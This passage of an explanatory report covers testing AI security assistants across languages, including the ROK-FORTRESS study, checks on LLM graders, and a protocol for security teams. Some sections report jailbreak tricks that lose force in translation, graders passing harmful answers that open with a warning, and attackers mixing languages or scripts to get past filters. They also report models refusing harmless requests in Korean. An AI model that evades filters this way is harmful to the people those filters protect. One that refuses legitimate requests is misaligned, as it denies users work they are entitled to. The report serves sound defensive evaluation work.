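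The developers also tested 200 phishing images in both prompt languages, so their results form four cells, split by prompt language and by type of material (text or images) instead of novelty. GPT-5 lost 3.9 points with the Chinese prompt on text and 7.2 points on images, an interaction of 3.3 points. The margin of error on that interaction is almost 10 points if the results are treated as independent, so the difference could easily be chance. Most of the image percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of images out of 200. For example, GPT-5's 75.6% would be 151.2 images.

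The study doesn't report results with Chinese prompts for the template and filtered sets, so even the comparison between rough and polished emails is missing one of its four cells.

### Translated, adapted and native-written messages

The non-English cells can contain three kinds of message.

| Kind of message | What matches the English test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | The attack and its local details | Odd wording and foreign names may reveal or hide the attack |
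| Locally adapted | The method of attack | A change of bank, law or agency may make detection easier or harder |
| Native-written | The general type of attack | No exact English counterpart, so comparisons need more messages |

For example, a team could take an English email that impersonates the US tax agency and translate it into Korean. A Korean employee would rarely receive such an email, and an assistant might flag it for that reason alone. An adapted version would impersonate the Korean tax agency and mention a Korean deadline. If the assistant did better or worse on the adapted version than on the English original, the cause could be the local details rather than the language.

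In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated these effects for harmful requests to chatbots. The researchers, from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, wrote 670 requests that mention particular places or institutions. Each has four versions, one for every combination of language (English or Korean) and local details (American or Korean). Native speakers replaced each American detail with a comparable Korean one, then translated the result back to check that the meaning was preserved. Another 565 requests have no local details and have just two versions, English and Korean.

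The researchers scored how much harmful content 14 models produced, on a scale from 0 to 100. Using Korean instead of English lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and using Korean details lowered it by about 4. The models appeared safer in Korean, but they also refused more of the harmless requests paired with the harmful ones, in some cases about twice as many as in English.

Lee and colleagues then calculated the same kind of interaction for language by subtracting its effect with Korean details from its effect with American details. After they corrected for testing 14 models, only K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, both Korean models, had a clear interaction, of 7.7 and 7.0 points. Ten of the 14 estimates were positive, but that could be chance. Even 670 requests per version were too few to establish smaller interactions.

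Many of the requests behind the main result contained jailbreak tricks that people had refined on American models. In a further experiment, the researchers removed the tricks and left short, direct requests, and the average effect of Korean fell from about 10 points to 0.9. Translation may have broken tricks that depended on English wording. On the direct requests, the five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were still safer in Korean, by 4.5 points on average. The five open models without a Korean focus, including DeepSeek V3.2, were less safe in Korean, by 6 points.

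Translation could weaken a phishing email in the same way. If the email persuades through an English turn of phrase, the Korean version is a weaker attack, and recall on it is poor evidence of how well a model would detect attacks by Korean-speaking criminals. ROK-FORTRESS tested whether models refuse requests, so the size and direction of its effects don't carry over to judging whether a message is an attack. A team could still use its design and write four versions of each of a few dozen phishing emails.

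Logs are easier to match across the two languages than emails, because a team can run Nikitchuk's simulated attacks on Windows machines set to each language and doesn't need a translator.

### Checking the automated graders

A program can check a verdict of "phishing" or "harmless" against the correct label. Explanations, advice and incident summaries require judgment, and researchers often use another LLM to grade them. If that LLM grades less reliably in one language, it can create a false performance gap between languages or hide a real one.

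Suppose 80% of an assistant's explanations are correct in both English and Telugu. The grader accepts every correct explanation, but it also accepts 5% of the wrong ones in English and 50% in Telugu. The measured scores are then 81% in English and 90% in Telugu, a nine-point difference caused entirely by the grader's errors.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-language exercise, led by Singapore's AI safety institute, that compared an automated grader with people. Institutes and government offices from several countries tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The project translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third LLM graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language then did the same.

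| Language | Grader disagreed with people |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

In the other four languages, including English, the grader and the people disagreed on no more than 5% of responses. The amount of training text does not fully explain the disagreement, since Japanese has far more than Telugu. The most common disagreement occurred when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information anyway, and the grader accepted the response because of the warning. A security assistant could similarly tell a user to be careful and then explain how to open the attachment.

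The figures are rough because they come from one run per language, few people checked each language, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. The choice of annotators also mattered. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some of the prompts no longer made sense as tests of misuse.

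Disagreement was higher in a later exercise on agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error.

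The exercise also shows how translation can break an agent test. The teams translated about 1,000 software tools along with the tasks. Sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. A tester who saw only the final score might blame the agent's grasp of the language. Seah and colleagues warn that 156 tasks per language were too few for firm conclusions about differences. At the better model's average pass rate of about 46%, the margin of error for one language is nearly 8 percentage points.

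In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as graders in 25 languages. The consistency of the models' judgements across languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Neither using a larger model nor training on multilingual data directly improved consistency, but combining several graders did.

Panels of graders still need to be checked in each language, because the best panel in English may be less accurate in another. Lee and colleagues compared 2,024 panels of three graders with human judgements. The best panel for the original English requests had an F1 of 0.882 on those requests, but only 0.754 on the fully Korean versions. The researchers therefore used a different panel, which was less accurate in English but had an F1 of at least 0.783 on every version.

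Researchers often omit such checks where they matter most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM graders in multilingual research. In 23, researchers compared the grader with people or known answers in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Eight papers had no check, and three of those graded text in low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) argues for varying the grader's prompt and model together, since a prompt that suits one grader may not suit another.

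### Testing the model and the product separately

In its July 2026 brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, recommends testing a model and the product built on it separately. When safety is worse outside English, the brief notes, the fault may lie in the model, the filters around it, or both. The brief concerns people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

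The same advice applies to security assistants, which have even more parts that can fail. A team can give the model all the evidence for an attack directly, then run the same attack through the whole product.

| Model alone | Whole product | Likely place to look |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the attack | Misses it | Parser, rules, retrieval of evidence or screening filter |
| Misses it | Catches it | Another detector in the product made up for the model |
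| Misses it | Misses it | The model, and possibly other parts as well |

If the German version of an attack never produces an alert, replacing the model will not help. Customers who can't access the underlying model can at least check whether an alert appeared and what evidence the product retrieved.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by how much the human raters disagreed, instead of giving one overall score. It prefers tests by native speakers to translated English benchmarks, partly because if a model has already seen an English benchmark in training, a translation of it isn't really new to the model. The brief therefore recommends keeping test sets private and regularly replacing old items. It also warns that attackers can get past filters by mixing languages or spelling one language in another's script. These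 recommendations come from industry practice, and the brief includes no experiments measuring how much each one improves a test.

### A protocol for security teams

A team could run the following test before it lets an assistant close alerts on its own.

1. **Choose the languages and define "new".** Start with the languages that appear in the organisation's own mail and logs. For an LLM, count an attack as new only if its first public description in any language came after the model's training data ended, and turn off web search during the test.
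2. **Fill the four cells.** Aim for at least 139 attacks in each, from as many campaigns or attack families as possible. Match the English and non-English attacks where possible, and add a separate group of native-written ones.
3. **Add harmless messages.** Aim for about 750 per language, including unusual but legitimate ones. Take them from real traffic, with private details removed.
4. **Fix the settings.** Choose the prompt and a threshold for each language on other messages, and don't adjust them after seeing the test results.
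5. **Test the product, then the model.** Run each item several times, and record whether an alert appeared, what evidence the assistant retrieved, what verdict it gave and whether it refused to answer.
6. **Check the graders.** Have two fluent analysts judge about 200 explanations per language, split between familiar and new attacks, without seeing the automated grades. If the grader disagrees with them on 10%, the margin on that figure is about 4 points.
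7. **Report every cell.** Give recall, the false-positive rate and their margins for each language, then the interaction. Work out how many false alarms and missed attacks these rates would produce in the organisation's own queue.
8. **Apply a rule written in advance.** For example, the assistant may close alerts in a language only if the lower end of the range for recall on new attacks is at least 80%. Otherwise, it can gather evidence while an analyst decides.

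The cell for new attacks in the other language will usually be the hardest to fill. Examples can come from recent incident reports, or native speakers can adapt recent English attacks. Even a small sample has some value. If an assistant catches 15 of 30 new attacks, its true recall is probably between 33% and 67%, which is low enough to rule out letting it close alerts. If it catches 27 of 30, the range is about 74% to 97%, which still doesn't meet the 80% rule because it extends below 80%.

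The team should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, the prompt or a filter. Running the old and new versions on the same messages makes changes much easier to detect. Suppose the old version missed 14 of 139 attacks and the new one misses 22. Treated as separate samples, the results differ by about 6 percentage points with a margin of error of 8, so the update might have made no difference. But suppose a message-by-message comparison shows that the new version misses ten attacks the old one caught and catches only two the old one missed. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

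Repeated tests also need fresh attacks, because a newer model's training data may cover last year's. The team should move the old attacks to the familiar cells and collect replacements. It should also keep the test messages private and check that the vendor doesn't train on customers' data, because otherwise the next version may have been trained on the test.
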